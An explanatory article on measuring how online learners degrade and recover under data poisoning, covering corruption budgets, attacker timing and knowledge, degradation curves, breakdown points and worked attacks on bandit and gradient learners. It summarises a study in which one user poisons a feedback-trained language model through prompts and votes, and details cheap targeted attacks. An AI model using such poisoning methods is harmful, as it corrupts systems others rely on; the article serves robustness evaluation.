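# Graceful degradation and recovery in online learning under data poisoning: how to measure and bound them

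## What does it mean to learn from a stream that is partly poisoned?

Many machine-learning systems keep learning after deployment. A spam filter changes as users mark messages, and a recommendation site re-ranks restaurants as ratings come in. An *online learner* is a system that updates its model or policy after each new observation or batch while in use. Its *feedback* is the labels, rewards or ratings it learns from. Its performance can suffer when someone falsifies part of the feedback (data poisoning), or when the world changes so that what the system learned earlier no longer holds (concept drift, or simply *drift*).

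*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the learning loop in three steps. The learner makes a prediction with its current model. When the true answer arrives, the learner compares it with the prediction to calculate a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The learner then uses the new example to update the model. In some applications the answer comes late or never, and the update has to wait.

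The simplest learner of this kind keeps one number. Suppose a site keeps a score for a restaurant from ratings between 0 and 1, by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + η (observation − old estimate)

where η, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. Say that honest ratings scatter narrowly around 0.8 and that η is 0.1. One fake rating of 0 moves the score from 0.8 to 0.72. Each honest rating after that closes a tenth of the remaining gap, on average, so that 22 rounds later less than a tenth of the damage is left. A rating from k rounds ago carries the weight η(1 − η)ᵏ, which is why the rule goes by the name of an exponentially weighted average. With a larger η each fake does more harm and the harm fades sooner. The score also follows a genuine change sooner.

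Most larger online learners work on the same plan. Online gradient descent, the method that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, chose for their analysis, keeps a list of parameters θ and updates them by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the answer, ℓ is the loss, and ∇ℓ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learner takes a small step in the opposite direction. If θ is a single number, there is no input, and the loss is ½(θ − y)², then the gradient is θ − y and the step is the same as the update to the restaurant score.

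### Counting the poison

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user can poison a feedback-trained language model for everybody, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. The model's output varies by chance, so the attacker can prompt it to produce the statement he wants and then reinforce that statement with his votes. The attack planted invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news. The number of attackers is a poor measure of such an attack, because the learner updates from votes and one user can cast many.

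Three units are in common use. The *poisoned share* ε is the fraction of feedback items that an adversary controls. The number of poisoned items, K, is the same quantity before one divides by the length of the stream. The *corruption budget* C takes in size as well as frequency: it is the total alteration of feedback over the whole run, summed over rounds. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced it for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions ("arms") and receives the reward of that arm only. Their definition is

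C ≥ Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

with rₜ(a) the honest reward of arm a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) the reward after tampering. Because of the maximum, the attacker pays for the largest alteration of the round even if the learner picked a different arm. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* charges for less: that 2020 paper counts only the alteration to the chosen arm. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, first describe C as a number of corrupted rounds and then adopt the sum. One has to check which C a theorem is about.

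For a stream of 10,000 restaurant ratings, with honest ones near 0.8, the units convert as follows.

| What the attacker does | Poisoned items K | Poisoned share ε | Budget C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 500 ratings with 0 | 500 | 5% | about 400 |
| Lowers 500 ratings by 0.2 | 500 | 5% | 100 |
| Lowers every rating by 0.04 | 10,000 | 100% | 400 |
| Adds 500 zeros to 10,000 honest ratings | 500 | 4.8% | undefined |

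The first and third attacks have the same budget, and if the attacker spreads the zeros evenly, both lower the average score to 0.76. But one changes a twentieth of the feedback and the other changes all of it. A filter that drops implausible ratings would catch the zeros but miss the small reductions. The last row has no budget because an added item has no honest value to subtract from. This matters when comparing papers, because Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, let the attacker modify K items, whereas Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri let the attacker insert them.

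When feedback lies between 0 and 1, each alteration is at most 1, so C is at most K, which is ε times the number of rounds. A guarantee against every attack with a budget of 500 therefore also covers every attack that replaces 5% of 10,000 items, provided the attacker has the same timing and knowledge in both cases. As the third row shows, a guarantee against replacing 5% of the items does not cover every attack with a budget of 500.

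The limit ε can apply to the whole run or to every part of it. If an adversary corrupts each round independently with probability 5%, about 500 of the 10,000 rounds are corrupt, with a standard deviation of about 22, and they are spread throughout the stream. Gupta and colleagues treat this case separately. A 5% cap on the whole run would also allow the first 500 rounds to all be corrupt. Kapoor and colleagues, whose model Gupta and colleagues cite, rule this out by requiring that, at every point in the run, at most a fixed fraction of the rounds so far be corrupt.

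The number of users an attacker must control per round can rise as users are added, even while the share they must control falls. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) presents a method for adjusting language models after their main training. To change the outcome significantly, an attacker must control on the order of √s/b user preferences per round, where s is the number of users and b is held fixed here. According to the paper, the attack gets harder as s grows. With a hundred times as many users, the attacker must indeed control about ten times as many, but these make up only a tenth of the previous share.

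### What the attacker can do with it

The same 5% of faulty items can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the attacker's powers. The first is the power to choose the content of each faulty item for its effect. Random errors in the restaurant ratings partly cancel, so they do less damage than zeros chosen by an attacker.

Timing matters at least as much. Forty-four zeros make up only 0.44% of the 10,000 ratings. Spread evenly, they lower the average score by less than 0.004, but if the attacker can place them all at the very end, the final score is 0.8 × 0.9⁴⁴, which is below 0.01. An attacker who can write only at fixed positions, for example because he controls one source that reports every hundredth round, cannot group them this way.

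Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. If he can read the current score and knows η, he can work out that two zeros take the restaurant from 0.8 to about 0.65, below a rival at 0.7, and save the rest of his budget until the score has climbed back. The bandit papers differ on whether the adversary sees the learner's choice before acting. In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the adversary observes all honest rewards up to the present round and the probabilities with which the learner will pick each arm, but must commit to its corruption before the learner draws an arm. In the linear bandit paper of 2020, the adversary observes the chosen arm first. The two adversaries are equivalent for a learner that picks arms by a deterministic rule, since the attacker can predict the choice. Randomising therefore protects the learner against the first adversary, but much less against the second.

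*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) compares attackers who alter the labels in a stream. A constant attacker applies the same alteration at every step. A greedy attacker uses the current batch and the learner's current state to look one update ahead, while a clairvoyant attacker has the entire future stream. In the paper's experiments, a well-calibrated greedy attack could do as well as a clairvoyant one. The experiments cover only one set of models, but they suggest that hiding future data from an attacker may protect the learner less than one would hope.

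Wang and Chaudhuri divided attacks into two threat models according to the attacker's objective. A *semi-online* attacker cares only about the model at the end of the stream, as when a company trains a classifier on incoming data and then deploys it. A *fully-online* attacker cares about the total harm across all rounds, as with a tool that forecasts prices while it learns. In the 2018 paper, both attackers know the whole stream, its order, the learning algorithm and any defence, and both can modify up to K items anywhere in the stream.

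The best timing for an attack depends on its objective. The 44 late zeros are an excellent semi-online attack but do poorly in the fully-online case, because they spoil only a few dozen rounds out of 10,000. Wang and Chaudhuri designed the Teach-and-Reinforce attack for the fully-online case. It alters an opening run of items to teach the wrong model, then alters items at regular intervals to keep that model in place. With 500 alterations, a fifth of them in the opening run, it alters the first 100 items and then every 25th.

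A year later, Wang and colleagues reused the terms "semi-online" and "fully-online" but changed their definitions. Their semi-online attacker still knows the whole stream and may add up to K items anywhere. Their fully-online attacker, the more realistic of the two, knows only the past, can add items only at preset positions, and aims to raise the learner's total loss on the clean examples only. "Fully-online" therefore describes only the attacker's goal in the earlier paper, but in this one it also means that the attacker has much weaker powers, so the two papers' fully-online results are not directly comparable.

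### Drift, which the learner ought to follow

Drift is a genuine change in the distribution that generates the data. Gama and colleagues define it as a difference between the joint distribution p(X, y) of inputs and answers at two times, and they classify it by which part changes. A change in p(X) alone is called virtual drift, though older papers use that term in several other ways. A change in p(y | X), the relation between input and answer, is called real drift. In their example, a reader looking for a flat wants news about dwelling houses. If the news portal starts to carry more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, the drift is virtual, because the inputs change but the right answers do not. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the drift is real, because the same article now calls for a different answer. Only a change that affects the prediction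 requires the learner to adapt.

Drift also differs in pace. It is sudden when, for example, engineers replace a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. In gradual drift, old and new overlap for a while, as when the house-buyer keeps going back to his earlier interests. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "gradual" only when two models coexist in this way, and calls a smooth change, like that of a sensor wearing out, "incremental". *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers count incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift, and measures the speed of both by the number of samples the change takes to complete. Drift can also be recurring, which means that an old distribution comes back, as with seasons and fashions.

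The learner should follow drift and ignore poisoning, but both arrive as unexpected data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that the first items from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise when drift is gradual, and Gama and colleagues therefore require a learner to adapt to change while resisting noise. Poisoning makes this harder than random noise does, because an attacker deliberately sustains it. Margiotta and colleagues observe that nobody alters the labels in an ordinary change of task, whereas a poisoner keeps adjusting them to steer the learner towards a chosen target.

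Statistics alone cannot always distinguish real change from poisoning. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) shows that a stream has drift exactly when the data depend statistically on time. By that test, an attack that begins halfway through also makes the received feedback drift. Suppose that every rating from round 5,001 on is 0. The kitchen may have become terrible, or a competitor may have replaced every rating while the food stayed as good as ever. The learner receives identical feedback in both cases and must give the same score, but the correct scores are 0 and 0.8, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. No algorithm can avoid this error without a further assumption, such as a limit on ε or a few ratings from a trusted source.

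Some cases are on the border between corruption and drift. Lykouris and colleagues count it as corruption when construction next door makes a restaurant temporarily less pleasant, because their model gives every arm one fixed reward distribution and treats any departure from it as corruption. By the definition above, this is drift, since nobody has falsified anything and a diner choosing where to eat tonight would want the restaurant's score to reflect the construction noise.

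### Clean loss, excess loss and regret

A poisoned learner can perform well on the feedback it receives because it is fitting that feedback, so its performance has to be measured on other data. *Clean loss* is the learner's loss on unpoisoned data from the current distribution, whatever feedback it was trained on. For the restaurant score with the loss ½(θ − y)², clean loss is ½(θ − μ)² + ½σ², where μ is the current average of honest ratings and σ is their standard deviation.

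The second term does not depend on the learner, but drift can change it. Suppose a new chef is worse and more erratic, so that μ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Even a perfect score now has a clean loss of 0.045, up from 0.005, so clean loss cannot return to its old value. Recovery is therefore better measured by *excess loss*, which is clean loss minus the loss of a stated reference model for the current distribution. With the true average as the reference, the excess loss of the score is ½(θ − μ)². It jumps to 0.08 when the chef arrives and, ignoring random scatter, falls to just under 0.01 after ten ratings.

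*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparator over the same rounds. Bandit papers use rewards instead of losses, which only reverses the sign. The comparator is often the best fixed choice in hindsight, which can be very weak under drift. If the chef arrives at round 5,001 of 10,000, the best fixed score is 0.6, which is wrong in every round and accumulates an excess loss of 200. A learner that starts at 0.8 accumulates about 0.4 with η = 0.1 and about 4 with η = 0.01, again without scatter. Measured against the fixed score, both have a regret near −200, although the second takes about ten times as long to adjust.

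Under poisoning, a definition of regret must also specify whether it uses rewards from before or after tampering. Lykouris and colleagues use the rewards after tampering. Gupta and colleagues prefer the honest averages, arguing that in cases like click fraud or fake reviews nobody cares about doing well on the fakes. In their example, the two definitions give very different results. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always 0, and in each round the adversary swaps them with probability one half. The arms then look alike, so over 10,000 rounds a learner with no other information picks the bad one about half the time and loses about 5,000 in honest reward. On the tampered rewards, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits has a regret of the order of the square root of 10,000, or 100, because its gains on the swapped rounds cancel its losses on the others.

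Evaluating a learner in use therefore requires two measurements. The degradation curve plots clean loss against the poisoned share ε. The recovery time is the number of steps from the onset of drift until excess loss is small again and stays small.

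## How can one measure whether performance falls smoothly as poisoning rises?

A degradation curve plots clean loss against the poisoned share. To draw one, the run is repeated at several poisoned shares with the same learner, settings, stream and attack. Scoring against the received feedback instead can make a learner look better or worse than it is. For example, if an attacker has flipped 20% of the labels in a two-class problem, even a perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels it receives. Clean loss is measured at the end of the stream for an attack on the final model, and averaged over all rounds for an attack on the whole run. Drift during the run would raise clean loss even without poisoning, so it is simplest to hold the honest distribution fixed.

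### Four summaries of one curve

Take two invented spam filters, A and B, with the following error rates on clean messages, in per cent.

| Poisoned share ε | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of A | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Error of B | 8 | 8 | 23 | 23 | 24 |

Four numbers summarise each curve. The initial slope is the rise in clean loss per percentage point of poisoning between zero and the lowest nonzero rate tested. The steepest rise is the largest slope between any two neighbouring test rates. The breakdown rate is the lowest poisoning rate at which clean loss passes a limit fixed in advance, here an error of 18%. The fourth number is the unweighted average of clean loss over the test rates.

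| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial slope | 1 | 0 |
| Steepest rise | 1 | 3.75 |
| Breakdown rate (limit 18%) | between 5% and 10% | between 1% and 5% |
| Average error | 17.2 | 17.2 |

B performs best on clean data and appears immune to poisoning in tests that stop at 1%. But its error nearly triples by 5%, and the average doesn't show this increase.

The steepest rise detects B's jump but understates how sharp it is, because 3.75 is an average over a gap of four points. If the whole jump happens between 1% and 1.1%, the true slope there is 150. Four more test rates, each halving the interval that contains the jump, would narrow that interval to a quarter of a point.

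The breakdown rate depends on the limit. If the limit is 25% instead of 18%, A breaks down between 10% and 20% poisoning and B does not break down within the tested range, which reverses their ranking. The average depends on how the tested rates are spaced. Joining the points with straight lines and averaging over the whole range from 0 to 20% gives 20 for A and 21 for B, so they no longer tie.

By the same straight lines, filter A has a lower error than B only when the poisoned share is between about 2% and 13%. B is the better choice for an operator who is sure the share is below 1%. But few operators know their poisoned share that precisely, and with B, misjudging it slightly can raise the error by 15 points.

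### A testable meaning of "graceful"

"Graceful degradation" is too vague to test until somebody says how much damage is acceptable at each rate. One way is to choose a function g(ε) before the experiment, continuous and with g(0) = 0, and to require

L(ε) − L(0) ≤ g(ε)

for every ε up to a stated maximum, where L(ε) is clean loss at poisoned share ε. The function has to come first, since one can always draw a g around a curve one has already seen.

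Suppose the operator of the spam filter allows 1.2 points of added error per point of poisoning. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the allowances are then 1.2, 6, 12 and 24 points. A adds 1, 5, 10 and 20 points, so it passes at every rate. B adds 0, 15, 15 and 16 points, so it passes at 1% and 20% but fails at 5% and 10%. An experimenter who tested only 1% and 20% would have wrongly concluded that B degrades gracefully.

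A learner that ignores its feedback passes every such test, because poison cannot change it, so the requirement should be paired with a limit on clean loss at ε = 0. The requirement also allows a sudden jump in error that stays below the ceiling. For example, a filter that adds no error up to 19% poisoning and 22 points at 20% would pass. If that is unacceptable, one can also require that L(ε₂) − L(ε₁) be at most g(ε₂ − ε₁) for any two rates ε₁ < ε₂. Between 1% and 5% poisoning, this allows a rise of 4.8 points, so B fails because it rises by 15.

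Real curves need not be straight near zero, even though a straight line is the obvious choice for g. Suppose a site keeps a plain average of its restaurant ratings, with an honest average of 0.8, and an attacker replaces a random share ε with zeros. The average falls by 0.8ε, and with the squared loss used earlier, the excess loss is 0.32ε², or 0.0008 at 5% poisoning and 0.0032 at 10%. The slope of the excess loss is zero at ε = 0, even though any share of fake ratings lowers the average.

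Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* that this pattern holds generally when the training objective varies analytically with ε and the clean optimum is well defined. Under these conditions, the learned parameters move in proportion to ε. Because clean loss is flat at its minimum, the added loss generically grows as ε². But when they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) followed roughly C·εᵃ, where the coefficient C and the non-integer exponent a both changed with model size and training time.

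To explain such exponents, they analysed a regression model whose data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The learner clips extreme values at a level tuned to the poisoned share. With a tail parameter of 2, the added loss grows as √ε when the number of dimensions grows along with the number of samples, and as ε when data are ample. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so a learner with such a curve fails every straight-line test once the test rates are low enough, however steep the line. Poisoning 0.01% of the data does a tenth of the damage of poisoning 1%, which makes the measured initial slope ten times as large if the lowest test rate is 0.01% as it is at 1%. These results concern training on a fixed body of data, and an online learner may behave differently, but they are a good reason to report the lowest test rate along with the slope.

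### The breakdown point, and the damage before it

Statisticians have had a measure of this kind since 1968, when Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the version for finite samples, which goes back to Donoho and Huber:

breakdown point = (1/n) · min { k : sup |T(x) − T(y)| = ∞ }

Here x is a sample of n items, T is the estimator, and the supremum runs over all samples y made from x by altering at most k items. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far.

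Five delivery times of 20, 22, 25, 27 and 31 minutes have a mean and median of 25. An attacker who can rewrite one entry can give the mean any value. With two entries he can move the median no further than 20 or 31, and he needs three to give it any value. In large samples the mean's breakdown point, 1/n, tends to 0 and the median's tends to 1/2. Davies and Gather show that 1/2 is the best possible for any estimator that shifts with the data, so that adding ten minutes to every delivery adds ten minutes to the estimate. Without that condition, an estimator can reach 1 trivially, for example by always returning 0.

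The breakdown point doesn't measure the damage done before breakdown. The median has the best breakdown point and the mean has the worst, but a small amount of poisoning can still move the median much more than the mean. Suppose 52% of a restaurant's honest ratings are 0.9 and the other 48% are 0.3, so the median is 0.9 and the mean is 0.61. If an attacker replaces a random 4% of the ratings with zeros, the ratings of 0.9 make up just under half of the total, and the median drops to 0.3. The mean drops only to 0.59.

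Ratings and error rates are bounded, so they cannot go to infinity and, by the formula, never break down. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) deals with the same problem for correlations, which lie between −1 and 1. Its criterion is the smallest contamination that gives two perfectly correlated variables a negative correlation. The breakdown rate of a learner likewise needs a finite limit. Davies and Gather object that replacing infinity with some large number would make the definition less simple, and the reversal of A and B under limits of 18% and 25% illustrates their objection. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) develops a broader definition that includes Donoho and Huber's as a special case, and provides confidence intervals for both the breakdown point and a curve of sensitivity to the number of contaminated items.

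The maxbias curve, as *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) defines it, plots the largest possible bias of an estimator against the contaminated fraction of the data. For the median of normally distributed data, the worst bias is 0.07 standard deviations at 5% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and it goes to infinity at 50%. The influence function, which measures the effect of an infinitesimal contamination, corresponds to the curve's initial slope. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) uses the influence function for infinitesimal contamination and the maxbias curve for a fixed fraction. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) treats the breakdown point and the sensitivity to contamination as closely related to the maxbias curve.

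A degradation curve records the damage from one stated attack, whereas a maxbias curve records the damage from the worst possible one. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) notes that maxbias curves can be calculated for only some estimators, even among classical ones.

### Can one number stand in for the curve?

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, wanted a measure of how much a drift detector deteriorates as poisoning increases. They proposed the relative loss of robustness, or RLR. For one poisoning level l it is

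RLR_l = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is a performance measure such as accuracy on the clean stream, and M_l is the same measure at level l. At 5% poisoning, filter B's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 77%, so its RLR is 15/92, or 0.163. A's is 5/90, or 0.056.

To combine several levels, the paper gives

RLR = (Σ ω_l RLR_l) / #L

where #L is the number of poisoned levels and the weights ω_l sum to 1. This divides twice. With equal weights of 1/#L the sum is already the average, and the second division makes the result #L times too small. The error does no harm when one compares methods over the same levels, but a learner tested at twice as many rates would score about half as much. The published tables do not follow the printed formula either. With five levels, as in the experiments, the formula cannot give more than 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95 and the best detector has the highest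 ones. They may show the share of performance retained. Anyone who reports an RLR should say which version it is.

Without the second division, and with equal weights, A scores 0.100 and B scores 0.125. The measure therefore ranks B as worse than A, but it does not show whether B has a cliff. A third filter, with errors of 8, 9.3, 14.4, 20.8 and 33.6% at the five rates, also scores 0.125, though its error rises in a straight line. Any average has this limitation, because a sudden early loss and a steady later one can add up to the same total.

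The weights can reverse the ranking. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest giving more weight to high poisoning levels when performance under intense attack is crucial. With all the weight on the 20% poisoning level, B scores 0.174 and A scores 0.222, so B ranks first despite its cliff. An aggregate is convenient for ranking many methods on many streams, provided it is reported with the steepest rise and the curve.

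### Which rates to test, and how many runs

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, tested simulated robots that learn from recorded behaviour. They corrupted 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the recordings and plotted the share of clean performance that each method retained. For ordinary behavioural cloning, which trains a controller to copy the recorded actions, they describe the decline as linear, with about 0.8 percentage points of retention lost per percentage point of contamination. They also report that retention falls below 50% at about 40% contamination, but a line with that slope would give 68% retention there and reach 50% only at 62.5% contamination. The line may average over kinds of poisoning that do unequal harm. Whatever the reason, a fitted line can give a breakdown rate far from the one in the data.

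Their learners train offline, on a fixed dataset, but the choice of poisoning rates matters in the same way for online learners. Testing only at 0 and 20% doesn't show how performance falls in between. From those two rates alone, filter B would seem to lose 0.8 points per percentage point of poisoning, a gentler slope than A's. It is better to space the rates by ratio, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30%, then add more where the curve is steep.

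At low poisoning rates, short runs often contain no poisoned items, so they test the learner only on clean feedback. If an adversary corrupts each step independently with probability 0.1%, a run of 500 steps has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, chance of containing no poison. A 95% chance of at least one poisoned item takes about 3,000 steps, and a 95% chance of at least five, if the attack needs that many to work, takes about 9,150. The experimenter can instead place an exact number of poisoned items, but at 0.1% even one requires 1,000 steps.

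The number of runs limits what one can conclude when no run fails. If a learner fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.095. So after 30 runs without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below almost 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

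The two problems make each other worse. Of 30 runs of 500 steps each at ε = 0.1%, only about 12 contain any poison. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate among such runs could still be as high as 22%.

An average over runs can also hide rare failures. If one run in 20 ends with an error of 50% and the others with 8%, the average is 10.1%, which looks like slight degradation. The fraction of runs that exceed the limit is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

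Estimating a slope takes more runs than estimating the error at a single poisoning rate. Suppose the error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each rate gets five runs. The difference in mean error between two rates then has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the rates are one point apart, the slope's standard error is also 1.3, which is larger than A's slope of 1. If they are 0.1 points apart, it is ten times as large. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise of one point, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 63 runs per rate. Noise also inflates the estimate of the steepest rise, because that estimate is the largest of several uncertain slopes, so a suspected cliff should be checked with new runs on both sides.

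Using the same honest stream and random seed at every poisoning rate removes some of the noise. Pandian and Baheri fixed the seed of the corruption so that every method received the same corrupted data. That makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the poisoned items should also vary between repetitions. Otherwise, the spread of the results will not reflect how much they depend on which items are poisoned.

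### Why a tried attack gives only a lower limit

Even a perfectly measured curve describes only the attack that produced it. Let L_a(ε) be the expected clean loss under attack a, and W(ε) the highest loss that any attack with the same powers could cause, so that L_a(ε) ≤ W(ε) for every attack one tries. If the loss exceeds the learner's allowance g(ε) under one attack, then W(ε) exceeds it too, and the learner has failed, apart from statistical error. A loss below g(ε) is less conclusive because the attack may have been weak. Showing that no attack with the same powers would exceed g(ε) requires a certificate, which is a proved upper limit on the damage.

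The gap can be very large. For example, the 44 late zeros that bring the restaurant score to nearly 0 would barely change the final score if they all came early.

More extreme poison does not always do more damage. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* describes simulations in which a cluster of outliers moves around a regression line. The robust estimators are noticeably biased only when the outliers are at an intermediate distance from the line, probably because the estimators discard distant outliers and those close to the line do little harm. A tester who used only distant outliers would have found almost no damage.

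The experimenter can raise the lower limit by trying several attacks, retuning each at every rate with full knowledge of the defence, and keeping the highest loss found. The experimenter can also check the result, because an attacker who controls 40% of the feedback can leave half of that share honest, so the worst damage at 40% is at least as great as at 20%. If the measured damage falls as ε rises, by more than chance would explain, the attack at the higher rate was not the worst available. In Pandian and Baheri's experiments, the performance of two comparison methods did not fall steadily as contamination rose. A worst-case reading of such curves should use, at each rate, the greatest damage found at that rate or any lower one.

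## Why can a learner that does well on clean feedback fail at a low poisoning rate?

A test on clean feedback measures degradation only at a poisoning rate of ε = 0, and degradation can rise steeply just above that rate. The learner may have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct its mistakes, or a fixed number of poisoned items may be enough to make it fail, however long the stream is. An attacker may also prepare the damage while accuracy holds steady, and sometimes the good score itself comes from poisoned feedback.

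### Efficient learners stop checking

Suppose a site recommends one of two restaurants to each visitor and receives feedback only on the one it recommended. Diners like the first restaurant 80% of the time and the second 60%, a gap Δ of 0.2. The site isn't given these rates, and it will serve a million visitors.

A standard method for this bandit problem is active arm elimination. The learner alternates between the two arms and keeps the average reward of each. After n tries of an arm, it puts a margin on either side of that arm's average:

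w(n) = √(L/n), with L = ln(2kT/δ)

Here k is the number of arms, T the number of rounds and δ the accepted chance of a mistake. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 1%, L is 19.8. The margin is the one Lykouris and colleagues use, without the extra term they add when they expect corruption. The learner permanently drops an arm as soon as its average falls below the other's by more than the sum of their margins.

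This works very well on clean feedback. The averages settle 0.2 apart, and, ignoring random scatter, the margins add up to less than that after 1,981 tries of each restaurant. The site then sends everybody to the better one. By that point it has lost about 400 satisfied diners out of a possible 800,000. Lykouris and colleagues prove a cautious limit of 36L/Δ², or about 17,800 tries of the worse restaurant, and even that many tries would lose only about 3,600 satisfied diners.

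Now suppose a competitor replaces the first 221 reports on the better restaurant with 0s. After 221 tries of each restaurant, the averages are 0 and about 0.6, and the two margins add up to 0.599, so the learner drops the better restaurant in round 442. It sends the remaining 999,558 visitors to the worse one, and about 200,000 fewer diners are satisfied as a result. The competitor has falsified 0.022% of the feedback, with a corruption budget of about 177. If he can also turn reports on the worse restaurant into 1s, he needs only 80 fake reports for each restaurant, 160 in all.

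Honest feedback cannot repair this, because the learner no longer collects feedback on the restaurant it dropped. The learner's breakdown rate also tends to zero as the run gets longer, because the number of fakes the competitor needs grows with L, and so only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a billion visitors he needs 297 fakes instead of 221, and his share of the feedback falls to 0.00003%.

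An experimenter who poisoned rounds at random would not see this failure. If a random 5% of all reports are false, always 0 for the better restaurant and 1 for the worse, the averages settle at 0.76 and 0.62. The learner still correctly drops the worse restaurant, after about 4,000 tries of each. The averages reverse order only when the random share of false reports reaches about 17%. The same learner can therefore look robust at 5% poisoning on one degradation curve and collapse at 0.02% on another, when the curves differ mainly in when the false reports arrive.

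A learner can be vulnerable to poisoning even if it never drops an arm for good. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm only tries apparently poor arms more and more rarely, yet both Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues name it as vulnerable to small corruptions. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that efficient learners in general have this weakness. If a learner's clean regret on two arms grows only as log T/Δ, it can try the worse arm only about log T/Δ² times, so there must be a long stretch in which it hardly tries that arm. An adversary who corrupts the rounds before such a stretch can make the better arm look like the worse one, and the learner won't detect the error until the stretch is over.

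However, this argument only shows that every efficient learner can be made to lose on the order of C. In the restaurant example, the site lost 200,000 diners to a budget of 177, so nearly all of that loss came from permanent elimination. Gupta and colleagues avoid permanent elimination with an algorithm that keeps trying every arm occasionally, and they prove a bound on its regret under corruption.

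### The number of poisoned items may not grow with the stream

Learners that fit a model by gradient descent discard nothing for good, but an attacker can drag them. Wang and colleagues analysed this for logistic regression, a model that gives each input feature a weight and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the weighted sum. As a defence, the learner ignores every input whose length, taken as a vector, exceeds R. The attacker wants the final weights to lie within a distance r of some target weights θ*. According to the theorem, he can do this whenever he may add

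K > c · log(λ/r)

items, where λ is the length of θ* and c doesn't depend on r.

The proof is short. The attacker builds each item so that it points from the current weights to the target. One update then moves the weights straight towards the target, by at least a fixed fraction q of the distance that is left. After K items, at most (1 − q)ᴷ of the original distance remains. For a small step size η, the proof gives

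q = ηγ / (1 + exp(λ²γ)), with γ = R / starting distance

Take η = 0.1, R = 1 and λ = 1, and let the target be the exact reverse of what the learner has learned, so that the starting distance is 2. A linear classifier with reversed weights gets wrong whatever the original got right. Then γ is 0.5 and q is 1.9%. About 160 items bring the weights within 0.1 of the target and about 280 bring them within 0.01. Each further factor of ten costs 121 more. (The theorem has λ where the proof needs the starting distance. In this example the correction comes to 36 items.)

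The calculation doesn't depend on how many clean items came before, provided the learned weights have the same length. The 280 poisoned items make up 2.7% of the stream after 10,000 clean items and 0.03% after a million.

A limit on length does little against this attack, because the attacker's items get shorter as the weights approach the target. Long items can even be less useful to the attacker. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, a single item of size 1.6 reaches the target exactly, whereas an attacker restricted to items of size 20 needs at least 551. Tightening the limit to R = 0.1 in the calculation above would raise the number of items the attacker needs from about 280 to about 2,170, but it would also throw out clean inputs longer than 0.1, which the learner needs.

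The theorem assumes a semi-online attacker, who can insert items anywhere and is judged only by the final model, so he puts all his poison after the last clean item. This is a strong assumption about timing, because a learner in continuous use has no last item, and any clean feedback after the attack starts to pull the weights back.

Whether the learner recovers from poisoned items fast enough depends on the task, as Wang and colleagues showed with two constructed tasks. Both use the same learner, with η = 1, R = 1 and all weights starting at zero, and the attacker may add one poisoned item for every ten clean ones. The easy task has one feature, which is 1 or −1, and its sign is the answer. The attacker cannot cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 features, and each clean example has a 1 or −1 in one of them and zeros elsewhere. Here the attacker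 can cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples, with a probability above 99%.

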